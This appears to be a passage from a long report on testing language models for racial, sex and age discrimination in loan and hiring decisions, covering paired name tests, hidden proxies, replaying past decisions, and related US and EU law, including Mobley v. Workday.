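*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) discusses almost the same expression for prosecutors who decide whether to charge a suspect. A prosecutor reads each file with only one name on it, so nobody can observe what she would have decided with the other name. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and researchers work around it by comparing averages over many decisions. With a language model, a tester can run both versions of the same file as often as necessary and measure τ for that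 file alone.

If the average gap between paired files is larger than chance would produce, the model's decisions depend on the changed words in at least some of the files tested. This result holds only for the model, prompt and mix of files used in the test. If a name makes a difference of five points in borderline files, which make up a fifth of a bank's applications, and no difference in the others, a test on borderline files will correctly find a gap of five points. A test on all applications will correctly find a gap of one. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used applications for teaching jobs in a large school district, so their average describes a real employer's mix of applicants.

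Names carry information about class as well as race, so a nonzero average difference between files that differ only in the name does not show that the model responded to race. Nor does it show that the model applies a rule that would extend to new files. Drawing conclusions from an average difference of zero is even riskier, because a model can apply a criterion that no single change reveals.

### Two rules and one refusal

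Suppose a lender's model applies two rules: debt payments may take up at most 40% of income, and the applicant must have spent at least two years in the current job. One applicant spends 45% of his income on debt and started his job a year ago. The table shows the decisions for his file and three altered versions.

| | Debt 45% of income | Debt 35% of income |
|---|---|---|
| One year in job | Refused | Refused |
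| Three years in job | Refused | Approved |

Suppose a model refuses an applicant under two rules, one against high debt and one against short employment, and either rule is enough to refuse him. Lowering only his debt doesn't change the decision, and neither does lengthening only his employment. A tester who changed one fact at a time would report that neither mattered, although the model applied both rules.

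Starting from an approved application avoids this problem. If the applicant has debt at 35% and three years in the job, changing either fact enough to break its rule brings a refusal. But approved applications mislead when the model accepts either of two strengths. If a guarantor or a house as security is enough, an applicant who has both will still be approved when the tester removes one. It is therefore worth starting from both approved and refused applications and changing some facts in pairs. Ten facts make 45 pairs, which is manageable.

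A lawful rule can hide a discriminatory one in the same way. If the rule about employment were instead a rule against Black applicants, a name test on files with 45% debt would show no difference, because the model would refuse every file whatever the name.

Even the complete table isn't enough to identify the rules. A points system would produce the same four decisions if it gave one point for each percentage point of debt below 50% and five points for each year in the job, with a pass mark of 25. The applicant's file scores 10, either single change brings it to 20, and both together bring it to 30. To tell the two explanations apart, the tester needs a file that would pass under one and fail under the other. An applicant with debt of 10% and one year in the job would pass under the points system, with 45 points, but fail the two-year rule.

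### When swapping names shows nothing

A name test can also find no effect because the model relies on another detail that is correlated with race. For example, a model might approve 50% of applicants from certain postcodes and 80% of all others, whatever their names. If 80% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants live in those postcodes, the model approves 56% of Black applicants and 77% of White ones. Swapping the name doesn't change the postcode, so the measured effect is zero.

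That zero is correct, because the name has no effect. But the bank can't conclude that its decisions have nothing to do with race. Swapping postcodes would reveal a 30-point effect, and the tester would then have to find out whether the postcode mattered as a sign of race or of something else, such as house prices. Comparing postcodes with similar house prices but different racial makeups would help.

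All this requires somebody to think of postcodes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes neutralising a list of proxies in each application and flagging the application if the decision changes. This takes only two runs per application, and every flag comes with a pair of versions that had different outcomes. Proxies missing from the list go undetected, as the paper acknowledges. (With a language model, the tester also has to rerun the flagged cases to rule out chance.)

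Sometimes a name affects decisions in opposite directions, and the effects cancel out. A model might favour Black names by six points in applications to charities and White names by six points in applications to banks. With equal numbers of charity and bank applications, the average is zero, and testing more pairs will not change that. Vohra and Ravikiran write that a null result means nothing without a detection floor, but a low floor doesn't rule out cancellation. The model would also pass an equivalence test, which checks only whether the average is small. Evidence about human employers gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) applied new statistical methods to earlier field experiments and found overwhelming evidence that the extent of discrimination varied between jobs.

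A tester can look for cancellation by comparing groups of files chosen in advance. Another way is to estimate each file's effect twice, in two separate sets of runs. The noise in one set is unrelated to the noise in the other, so

covariance(estimate 1, estimate 2) = variance of τ between files

If the name has the same effect in every file, or no effect in any, the covariance is about zero. If it helps in some files and hurts in others, files with a high first estimate will tend to have a high second one. Kline and colleagues used the same idea when they compared waves of applications to each company. JobFair, a method Wang and colleagues published in 2024, also treats the average shift and the spread as separate components of bias, according to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026).

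Clear-cut files, which nearly always pass or nearly always fail, leave little room for a gap, so finding no gap in them is weak evidence about borderline applicants. If adding a modest amount of income, such as $5,000, also changes no decisions, the files were too clear-cut for the test to be informative.

A criterion may also apply only in conditions that the tester left out. Suppose the name changes the score by 30 points, but only when the applicant has a gap in employment. Files without gaps would show no effect, and if 2% of the files had one, the average effect would be 0.6 points, which most tests would miss. In practice, the racial differences that Karvonen and Marks found were mostly small until the prompt included an employer's own text. A null result applies only to the conditions tested, so a bank needs test files with the oddities that its real applications contain.

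### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

In 1993, Heckman and Siegelman argued that even a perfectly matched field experiment could show discrimination where there was none, or fail to detect it where it existed. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) sets out the argument in equations and proposes a remedy.

An employer judges applicants partly by what the résumé shows, X, and partly by qualities that it leaves out, such as reliability. The employer calls those whose total seems likely to pass a bar, c. Researchers give both groups the same X. Suppose the hidden qualities also have the same average in both groups, but vary more in one of them. If they follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and a discriminating employer deducts a penalty g from Black applicants, the callback rates are

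White: Φ[(X − c) / σ_W]

Black: Φ[(X − g − c) / σ_B]

where Φ is the area under the normal curve up to that point.

Suppose an employer applies the same bar to both groups, and applicants' hidden qualities have a standard deviation of 1 point for White applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants. If their résumés fall one point short of the bar, the employer calls 15.9% of White applicants and 10.6% of Black applicants. Applicants need unusually good hidden qualities to pass, and these are more common among White applicants because their hidden qualities vary more. If the résumés are one point above the bar, only applicants with unusually poor hidden qualities fail. These are also more common among White applicants, so the rates become 84.1% for White applicants and 89.4% for Black applicants. The apparent discrimination reverses even though the employer treats race the same way in both cases.

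Variation can also hide a real penalty. If σ_B is 1.25 and the penalty is 0.25, the weaker résumé gets calls 15.9% of the time under either name.

Neumark's remedy is to send résumés of different quality. A better résumé should help a group less if its hidden qualities vary more, because the résumé then accounts for less of the total variation. The table continues the example with the concealed penalty and gives positions on the normal curve in brackets.

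| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé one point below the bar | 15.9% (−1.0) | 15.9% (−1.0) |
| Résumé half a point below the bar | 30.9% (−0.5) | 27.4% (−0.6) |

The better résumé moves White applicants by 0.5 and Black applicants by 0.4. Dividing 0.5 by 0.4 gives 1.25, the relative standard deviation for Black applicants. With the weaker résumé, Black applicants are at −1, and multiplying this by 1.25 gives −1.25. The penalty is the 0.25 difference between this adjusted position and the higher position of White applicants with the same résumé.

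The calculation assumes that hidden qualities follow a normal curve, that employers use a cutoff, and that a better résumé adds equally to both groups' perceived productivity. The last assumption can be partly tested if the résumés vary in several ways. If the groups differ only in how much their hidden qualities vary, and experience has 80% as large an effect for Black applicants as for White applicants, academic honours should also have 80% as large an effect.

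Few researchers had collected the data Neumark's correction needs, but Bertrand and Mullainathan had used stronger and weaker résumés. Experience, an email address and academic honours all had larger effects for White names. In Neumark's model, this would suggest that hidden qualities vary more among Black applicants. Since employers called fewer than 11% of applicants in any group, the résumés presumably fell below the bar, where greater variation improves an applicant's chances. If so, the real penalty for Black applicants was larger than the callback gap suggests. But employers may have given Black applicants less credit for the same experience, which would violate the assumption the correction depends on.

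### How far the objection applies to a model

The hidden qualities are less of a problem in a test of a language model, because the model receives only the text and the tester has all of it. Neumark notes that paper applications are similar, since an employer who sees only the résumé should treat identical résumés identically. To explain why callbacks vary, Neumark therefore has to assume that firms differ or make errors in their guesses. A model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the applicant, such as random sampling.

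If changing the name changes a model's decisions, the decisions depend on the name, whatever the reason. It is harder to interpret the difference as a penalty for race. A model trained on human writing may associate a name with facts that the file omits, such as savings or school quality, and may treat those facts as more uncertain for some names. The size and even the direction of the gap could then depend on how strong the test files are.

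Testers can address this by running the name test on weak, middling and strong files and reporting each result. Neumark's correction is harder to apply to language models. If extra income helps applicants with Black names less, the model may treat income as less reliable evidence about them, or it may just give their income less weight. The correction assumes that the second doesn't happen. Adding the missing fact would be more informative. If the gap closes when both files include a verified savings balance, an inference about savings probably caused the gap.

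Such an inference would not excuse the lender. Neumark points out that US employers may not make assumptions about racial differences in qualities that an application doesn't show, so a gap caused by an assumed difference in averages still counts as discrimination. He treats a gap caused only by a difference in how much those qualities vary as largely an artefact of the experiment. He may be right about the employer's prejudice, but an applicant refused for that reason would have succeeded with another name.

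### Can a tester change race and nothing else?

Heckman and Siegelman assume that it makes sense to change an applicant's race and keep everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that it does not. Her title refers to a 1984 television comedy sketch in which Murphy goes out in white makeup and gets a $50,000 bank loan without collateral or identification.

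Many statisticians hold that something can be a cause only if an experimenter could in principle change it. Nobody can change a person's race while keeping her schooling, address and work history the same. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid this problem by studying the decision-maker's perception of race. An experimenter can change the race an employer perceives without changing anything that happened to the applicant earlier.

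Holding other details equal only makes sense if the decision-maker is not responsible for earlier events that shaped them. *Timing Is Everything*, a 2007 blog post by Greiner, gives an example of each case. The law usually doesn't hold an employer responsible for discrimination at an applicant's school, so a study can compare applicants with equal education. A university that spends less on women's sports because women show less interest may be in a different position, since earlier stereotypes probably shaped that interest. Comparing men and women with equal interest would leave out part of the problem the law is meant to address.

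Kohler-Hausmann replies that employers perceive credentials in light of the applicant's race, rather than perceiving them first and adding race afterwards. An employer who knows that Black neighbourhoods often have worse-funded schools may read the same high school diploma differently under a Black name. Specifying a mostly White school would introduce other assumptions. She and Hu compare this to a society that believes in witches, where people see a woman waving a stick as a witch casting a spell if she is wearing a pointed hat, and as a woman moving a branch if she isn't.

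A language model represents the word "diploma" with numbers that depend on the text before it, including the name, so the model may process an identical credential differently in the two versions.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, take a middle position. They divide race into elements, some of which an experimenter can vary, and suggest measuring the effect of exposure to a racial cue. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that a name on a résumé signals race but is not part of it. In his account, the experimenter keeps the person's race the same and changes the signal to what it would normally be if their race were different.

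Weinberger compares testing whether a social category such as race affects decisions to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Authenticity matters because of social conventions, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. In the same way, a category can be a social construction and still affect decisions through its signals. Weinberger adds that a claim of racial discrimination would be weaker if the person would have received the same treatment had they been of another race.

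A tester can say exactly which words changed and measure what happened without first settling what race is, which answers the charge that a paired test makes no sense. Kohler-Hausmann herself calls audit studies important and valuable. In her view, they provide evidence of discrimination because people judge that the two applicants deserve the same answer, given what race means in their society, not because the researcher has isolated race.

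Names can suggest income or a criminal record, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to say whether such beliefs are part of perceiving race or a separate influence to remove. They are right that the data can't settle this. Suppose typical Black names lower approval by six points, and Black names matched with White ones on perceived class lower it by two. The six-point drop is what applicants with typical Black names face, while the two-point drop is closer to the effect of race apart from class. Neither is the true effect of race in general, so testers have to say which one they measured.

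A case that Weinberger takes from Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman shows that the result of a paired test can depend on which details the tester changes. An employer fires a man because he is married to a man. If the tester changes only the employee's sex, the employee becomes a woman married to a man and keeps her job, so sex made the difference. If the tester also changes the spouse's sex, the employee becomes a woman married to a woman and is still fired, so by this comparison sex made no difference. A tester who changes "he" to "she" in a file that mentions a husband makes the same choice about the spouse, whether or not they notice.

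Another problem with applying the perception approach to language models is that it assumes, as Kohler-Hausmann explains, that how a decision-maker comes to perceive race doesn't affect the decision. Tonneau and colleagues found that it often does. For models where it does, there is no single effect of perceived race to measure, so a result from names applies only to names until another signal confirms it.

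### When to attribute a criterion

One reversed decision is not enough to establish that a model applies a criterion. The effect should hold across different wordings, sets of cases and signals of the same trait. If a gap appears with the names DaShawn and Tanisha but not with Jalen and Nia or when race is stated directly, class explains the gap at least as well as race does.

A proposed rule should also predict decisions on new files. In the lending example, the tester would write down the predictions of the two-rule explanation and the points system before running any new cases. The most useful files are those on which the predictions differ, such as the applicant with 10% debt and one year in the job. A rule that predicts 75% of decisions correctly has little support if the model refuses 70% of the files, because predicting refusal every time would be almost as accurate. A search through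 hundreds of details will also turn up some that fit by chance, so an implausible rule, such as one about even house numbers, would need much better evidence than one about debt.

Evidence from inside the model can strengthen the case, but an association alone is not enough. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* gives the example of a model that links a surname to an elite university. That link does not show that the model will favour the surname in a later decision. Karvonen and Marks's experiment is better evidence because neutralising the model's internal race direction changed its decisions.

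By these standards, Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5-turbo support a claim about racially distinctive names under one prompt. Concluding that the criterion is race requires a further inference. Karvonen and Marks make a stronger case for race as a criterion, at least for IT jobs, because they varied the signal and the prompt and also had the internal evidence.

### A criterion is not an intention

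A criterion describes how decisions vary with the contents of a file, while an intention is a purpose. Some claims under the US Constitution require proof of a purpose. Kohler-Hausmann cites *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, a 1979 Supreme Court case that requires proof that the decision-maker acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

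A count of discordant pairs can't show that a model has an aim concerning the people affected by its decisions. A model may refuse more people from one postcode without any such aim, because its training data linked the postcode to unpaid loans. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have aims, but a tester can establish that the postcode is a criterion without taking a side.

A bank's staff can have intentions that don't show up in the model's decisions. If a manager instructs the model to prefer White applicants and the instruction has no effect, the manager intended to discriminate, but a paired test will show no gap. Better evidence of intent is the instruction itself, the manager's emails, and what the bank did when it learned of a problem. A paired test also can't distinguish a bank that keeps a model with a ten-point racial gap because the model is cheap from one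 that keeps it because of whom it refuses. Only the second bank has the purpose that the Court described.

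## Replaying one past decision for a court or agency

Suppose Lakisha Washington complains to a court that a bank's model refused her a loan because of her name. Tests on other files may show that the model usually favours White names, but her own application might have failed under any name. A replay would give more direct evidence. A tester would run her recorded file through the same model again, both unchanged and under the name Emily Walsh. A replay is possible only if the bank kept far more than her application form.

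### What a faithful replay needs

The model has to receive the same input under the same conditions, so the record should include:

- the complete prompt, with the bank's standing instructions, its lending policy as worded that day, and any other applicants' files that shared the prompt
- the documents that the software retrieved, such as a credit report, as they stood at the time
- the results of any tools the model used
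- the exact model version, as opposed to a general product name that the provider points at its newest release
- the settings, such as temperature, any limit on which words the model could pick, and how long it could reason before answering
- the full output, and what the bank did with it, such as applying a cutoff or passing it to a loan officer.

If anything on this list is missing, the test can give the wrong answer. If the bank's software misread Washington's income as $5,200 instead of $52,000, a tester who works from her application form will give the model the correct figure. The model will probably approve her, and the tester may never discover the real reason for the refusal.

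The tester can check the reconstruction by running the unchanged file many times. If the model approves it in all 300 runs, its refusal rate under these conditions is probably below 1%. Either the original refusal was a rare accident or, more likely, something is missing from the record. Some refusals are less informative, because a faulty reconstruction can produce them too. If the bank logged the probability of "no" at the time, the tester can compare it with the probability in the replay.

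The law requires companies to keep some of this material. US lenders must keep a consumer's application, and other recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. Federal rules require private employers to keep job applications for one year. California requires four years, and since October 2025 its rule has covered data from automated decision systems. But these rules concern records, so a company can comply with them without keeping a working copy of the model.

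### When the model has changed or gone

Running Washington's file on a newer version of the model shows how that version treats it, but is weak evidence of how the older version did. Even the direction of a gap can change between versions, as it did between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

A bank can store an open-weight model that it runs on its own computers and use it again years later. If the bank rents a model instead, the provider may have withdrawn the old version from sale but still hold a copy, in which case the parties would need the provider's cooperation or a court order to use it.

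Vendors can have trouble replaying their own past decisions. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues asked the hiring-software company pymetrics to run 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models. The company had changed its infrastructure over the years, and the researchers got results for only 939 of the applicants. The models always return the same score for the same input, so they are much easier to replay than a language model.

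If no copy of the model survives, the court has only the logged output, any tests run on that version, and the bank's other decisions from the same period. None of these shows what the model would have done with Washington's file under another name. A lender that expects complaints could record that evidence in advance by running each refused file under several names on the day of the decision and storing the answers.

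### Would this refusal have been an approval?

Suppose the bank kept everything needed to replay the decision, and in thousands of runs the model approves the file 70% of the time under Walsh's name and 60% of the time under Washington's. The name clearly affects the model's decisions on this file. But the bank originally ran the file only once, under Washington's name, and the model refused it.

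A tester who now runs the file once as Walsh's has a 70% chance of an approval. Washington's own file, run again unchanged, has a 60% chance, so most of the 70% comes from giving the file a second try. A single approval as Walsh therefore wouldn't prove that the name cost Washington the loan, and a replay needs repeated unchanged runs as a baseline. A tester needs about 350 runs of each version to have the usual 80% chance of finding a significant difference between a 70% approval rate and a 60% one.

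Even with exact refusal rates, we can't tell what the model would have decided that day under the other name. Suppose the bank could have run the file on any of 100 occasions, and that on each one the model would have given a definite answer under either name. It would have refused Washington on 40 of them and Walsh on 30. We can't tell from these rates on how many occasions it would have refused both.

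| Overlap of the refusals | Both refused | Only Washington refused | Only Walsh refused | Both approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| No connection | 12 | 28 | 18 | 42 |
| As small as possible | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

All three rows fit the measured rates. In the first row, 10 of Washington's 40 refusals (25%) would have been approvals under Walsh's name. In the last row, all 40 (100%) would have been. The middle row gives 70%, the approval rate of a fresh run under Walsh's name, but it assumes that the chance events behind the two answers are independent.

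In general, if the approval rate is q under the applicant's real name and p under the other name, the share of her refusals that would have been approvals lies between

max(0, p − q) / (1 − q) and min(p, 1 − q) / (1 − q)

More runs make the estimates of p and q more precise but don't narrow the range between these limits, because each run uses only one name. A tester can therefore measure the average effect of a name on one file, but not its effect on a particular run.

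How much this matters depends on the rates:

| Approved as Walsh | Approved as Washington | Refusals that would have been approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 65% | 86% to 100% |
| 70% | 60% | 25% to 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 0% to 100% |
| 30% | 20% | 12.5% to 37.5% |

The first row describes a model that always gives the same answer to the same file. A lender can come close to this by setting the temperature to zero, though small variations between runs remain. In the fourth row, the name has no effect on the approval rate, but judging by the rates alone, it could still have decided every refusal. For that to happen, the same chance events would have to favour one name in some runs and the other name in others.

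### Reusing the same random draws

A tester could get a single answer by keeping the randomness of the original run and changing only the name. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe a way to do this. At each step, their software draws a random number G for every word the model might choose next, adds it to the logarithm of that word's probability P, and picks the word with the highest total:

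log P(word) + G(word)

The software draws random numbers from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that it picks each word as often as the word's probability requires. It stores the state of its random number generator at every step so that it can recreate the same draws after somebody changes the text.

For a one-word decision, this amounts to drawing one number between 0 and 1 and approving the loan if the number is below the approval rate. Suppose the draw was 0.65. The model refused Washington because the draw was above 0.60, but it would have approved Walsh because the draw was below 0.70. If the draw had been 0.85, the model would have refused both. Washington is refused on every draw from 0.60 to 1, and a quarter of that range lies below 0.70. The method therefore always gives the lower limit, 25%, for a one-word decision.

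It does so because of an added assumption called counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate it with two words, A and B, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the software picked A, and a change in the text raises A's probability to 70%, the software must still pick A when it reuses the same draws. This doesn't follow from the probabilities, though it seems sensible. Another sampler could approve Washington when the draw is below 0.60 and Walsh when it is above 0.30. It would produce the same approval rates of 60% and 70%, but Walsh would be approved on every draw where Washington was refused.

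An ordinary sampler can have a similar effect to that seemingly contrived one. Some software sorts the possible words from most to least probable before making the draw. If the approval rate is 55% for Walsh and 45% for Washington, "yes" comes first in Walsh's list and "no" comes first in Washington's. The same draw picks the same place in each list, so the two women always get opposite answers, and Walsh would have been approved every time Washington was refused. With the Gumbel method, Walsh would have been approved in 18% of the cases where Washington was refused.

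If a bank recorded its random draws and still has the software that used them, a replay can correctly show what that software would have done. But it would be strange for Washington's case to depend on this. Two banks that approve the same people at the same rates could get different verdicts because their software lists words in a different order. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of method matters, and cite other researchers who argue that counterfactual stability needs to be justified for each application.

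Replaying a decision is harder when the model reasons before answering. In one of their examples, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and the researchers changed her name to Maeve and reused the same random draws. The new story followed the old one for a while, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return and got him back, while Lyra had ended up alone. A chain of thought about a loan could diverge in the same way. The stored draws would then apply to different sentences, and the 25% figure would no longer hold. Fixing the random seed isn't enough, because the draws also have to line up with the same steps in the text.

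Most banks won't have stored the draws. Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), infer possible draws from the text the model produced. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered draws to rewrite student work as it might have looked with a different score. In Washington's case, a one-word refusal shows only that the draw was between 0.60 and 1, so the inferred chance that Walsh would have been approved is 25%, again assuming stability.

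### But-for causation

American law has its own version of the paired test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Gerald Bostock, whose employer fired him after he joined a gay softball league. The federal law on job discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, doesn't mention sexual orientation. The Court asked whether Bostock would have kept his job if his sex had been different. In the Court's words, the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

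The Court compared two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men. If the employer fires only the man, his sex made the difference. Justice Alito objected in his dissent that the two employees also differ in sexual orientation, which is what such an employer cares about. The same disagreement arises in the case of the man with a husband. The Court settled it for Title VII by changing only the employee's sex.

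*Bostock* also explains that an event can have several but-for causes. Washington's missed payment and her name could both have been necessary for the refusal, so the bank would not win merely by showing that the missed payment mattered.

The Court's test is easy to apply when the facts determine the outcome. It is harder to apply to a model that approves one version 70% of the time and the other 60%. Given those rates, the share of refusals of the second version that would have been approvals under the first could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. American civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and that range allows either answer. With approval rates of 95% and 65%, the share is at least about 86%, well above one half. With rates of 30% and 20%, it can't exceed 37.5%, so the rates alone would count against the applicant.

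Courts have faced a similar problem in toxic-chemical cases, where nobody can tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway. Some have asked whether exposure at least doubled the risk. Washington's name raises her risk of refusal from 30% to 40%, so she would fail that test. But doubling the risk only guarantees that the probability that the name decided the case is at least 50%. An applicant could fail the test even though her name did decide her case.

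Title VII offers employees an easier standard as well. Since 1991, a plaintiff can establish a violation by showing that race or sex was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also contributed. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway can avoid paying damages, but it has still broken the law. A measured drop of ten points on the applicant's own file seems to fit this standard better, although a model's dependence on a name is not obviously a motive. Age claims don't have this option, because the Supreme Court held in 2009 that age must be a but-for cause. (Loans fall under a separate statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though courts often borrow reasoning from employment cases.)

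### Can the tester sue?

To sue in US federal court, a person must have suffered an injury of her own. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester had asked about apartments she did not intend to rent, and the company falsely told her that none were available. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about housing. It did not allow her White fellow tester, who had been told the truth, to sue on that basis.

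The law is less settled for jobs. A federal appeals court ruled in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000) that testers could sue under Title VII even though they didn't want the jobs. A 2023 Supreme Court case about hotel websites and disability could have clarified testers' rights, but the Court dismissed it as moot.

A researcher who runs invented loan files on a copy of a bank's model is in a weaker position than any of these testers. The bank has not lied to her or turned her down, so she probably couldn't sue on her own behalf. Washington could still use her results as expert evidence.

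### A right to an explanation in Europe

In the European Union, an applicant can ask for an explanation without first proving discrimination. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The firm that produced the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused to explain it fully, claiming the details were a trade secret.

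The Court held that people subject to fully automated decisions of this kind have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

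In the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union also mentions something close to a replay. It says that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This wording makes such a comparison one acceptable form of explanation, though commentators could easily turn it into a duty. The Court is similarly cautious in its own summary, saying that this "could in particular be appropriate".

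For a language model, the explanation should come from running the model on the changed file. Mayne and colleagues found that models rarely identified the smallest change that would reverse their own predictions, so a bank that asked its model for that change could easily give the applicant false information. In CK's case, the Austrian court noted that the information she received suggested she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had found the opposite. If the model's answers vary between runs, an honest explanation would also have to give rates, for example that $5,000 more income would have raised her chance of approval from 60% to 85%.

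### What disparate-impact claims need instead

A replay addresses disparate treatment, but a disparate-impact claim under Title VII has different elements. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice produces a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

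Paired tests don't establish the size of a disparity between groups, since that depends on who applies and how their qualifications are distributed. They also can't show that a requirement predicts good work. They can help identify the practice responsible for a disparity, for instance by changing applicants' postcodes. Testing an alternative would require running the whole pool of applicants through the changed system and comparing the groups' selection rates again.

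Bommasani and colleagues studied a real pool of applicants, using records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics had screened all of the applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Its software, which is not a language model, scores people on how they play, so changing the name on an application would not change the score.

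Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then counted each position as having adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough applicants who reported their race. On this measure, 10.62% of those 772, or about 82 positions, had an adverse impact on Black applicants. This figure is corrected for the large number of tests; without the correction, it would be 17.6%. The roughly 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of all those in the analysis. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 would have gone through.

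The researchers explain the difference between the two results with an extreme example. If an employer recommended only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs, the overall recommendation rates for men and women could be identical. The researchers don't conclude that any employer broke the law. They had no measure of whether the games predicted performance and could not tell whether a less discriminatory method existed. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, which may have hidden further disparities.

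New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144 of 2021, also requires a comparison of selection rates. Employers must have the tool independently audited within the year before they use it. The auditor divides the selection rate of each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two by the rate of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

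A paired test would not satisfy this rule. Separately, Bommasani and colleagues warn that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers, which would produce the kind of average that hid the disparities at pymetrics.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools rests mainly on disparate impact. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him from more than 100 jobs, in some cases within hours. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

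In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that she considered the central issue to be whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on these applicants. She thought common evidence could resolve that issue even if employers gave the software's recommendations different weight. HR Dive (2026) reported in March that she had ruled that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that point before the case ended.

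In September 2026, the applicants asked for permission to sue as a class over alleged bias based on race, sex, age and disability. Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that they argued individual lawsuits would be unrealistic because the case was so expensive and complex. Replaying the decision for each rejected person would be unrealistic for the same reasons.

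Lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that usually represents employers, described the applicants' evidence in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Black applicants' rejection rates reportedly differed from what chance would produce by more than 18 standard deviations, and women's by more than 15. In their motion, the applicants also cite rejections at night and on weekends as a sign that no human was involved. None of the evidence the lawyers describe is a paired test.

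The standard deviations show that chance does not explain the gap, but they are a poor measure of its size. With a million applications from each of two groups, pass rates of 50% and 49% would differ by about 14 standard deviations, yet their ratio would be 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. A court would need the pass rates themselves, preferably for each position.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed class and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), the company argues that customers configure the software differently and make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. It denies discriminating and says that its technology assesses only qualifications. The judge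 plans to hear arguments on the class in March 2027. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

Workday's reply about qualifications would better answer a claim of disparate treatment. The applicants in *Mobley* can still win even if paired tests show that changing the name never changes the result. They would need a qualification that the software considers to screen out one group more often, and Workday to be unable to justify it.

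### Federal policy and the weight of bias testing

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws. The order does not repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still rely on them, as those in *Mobley* do. But people who can't afford a lawyer have lost much of the help they might have had from federal agencies.

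States differ on how much bias testing should count. Under California's employment rules of October 2025, evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. Relevant factors include the quality, scope and recency of the tests, their results, and what the employer did about them. A single paired test on an outdated model would presumably count for little. Texas has a narrower law, which took effect in January 2026 and prohibits developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate. It states that disparate impact alone does not prove intent, and it offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing.

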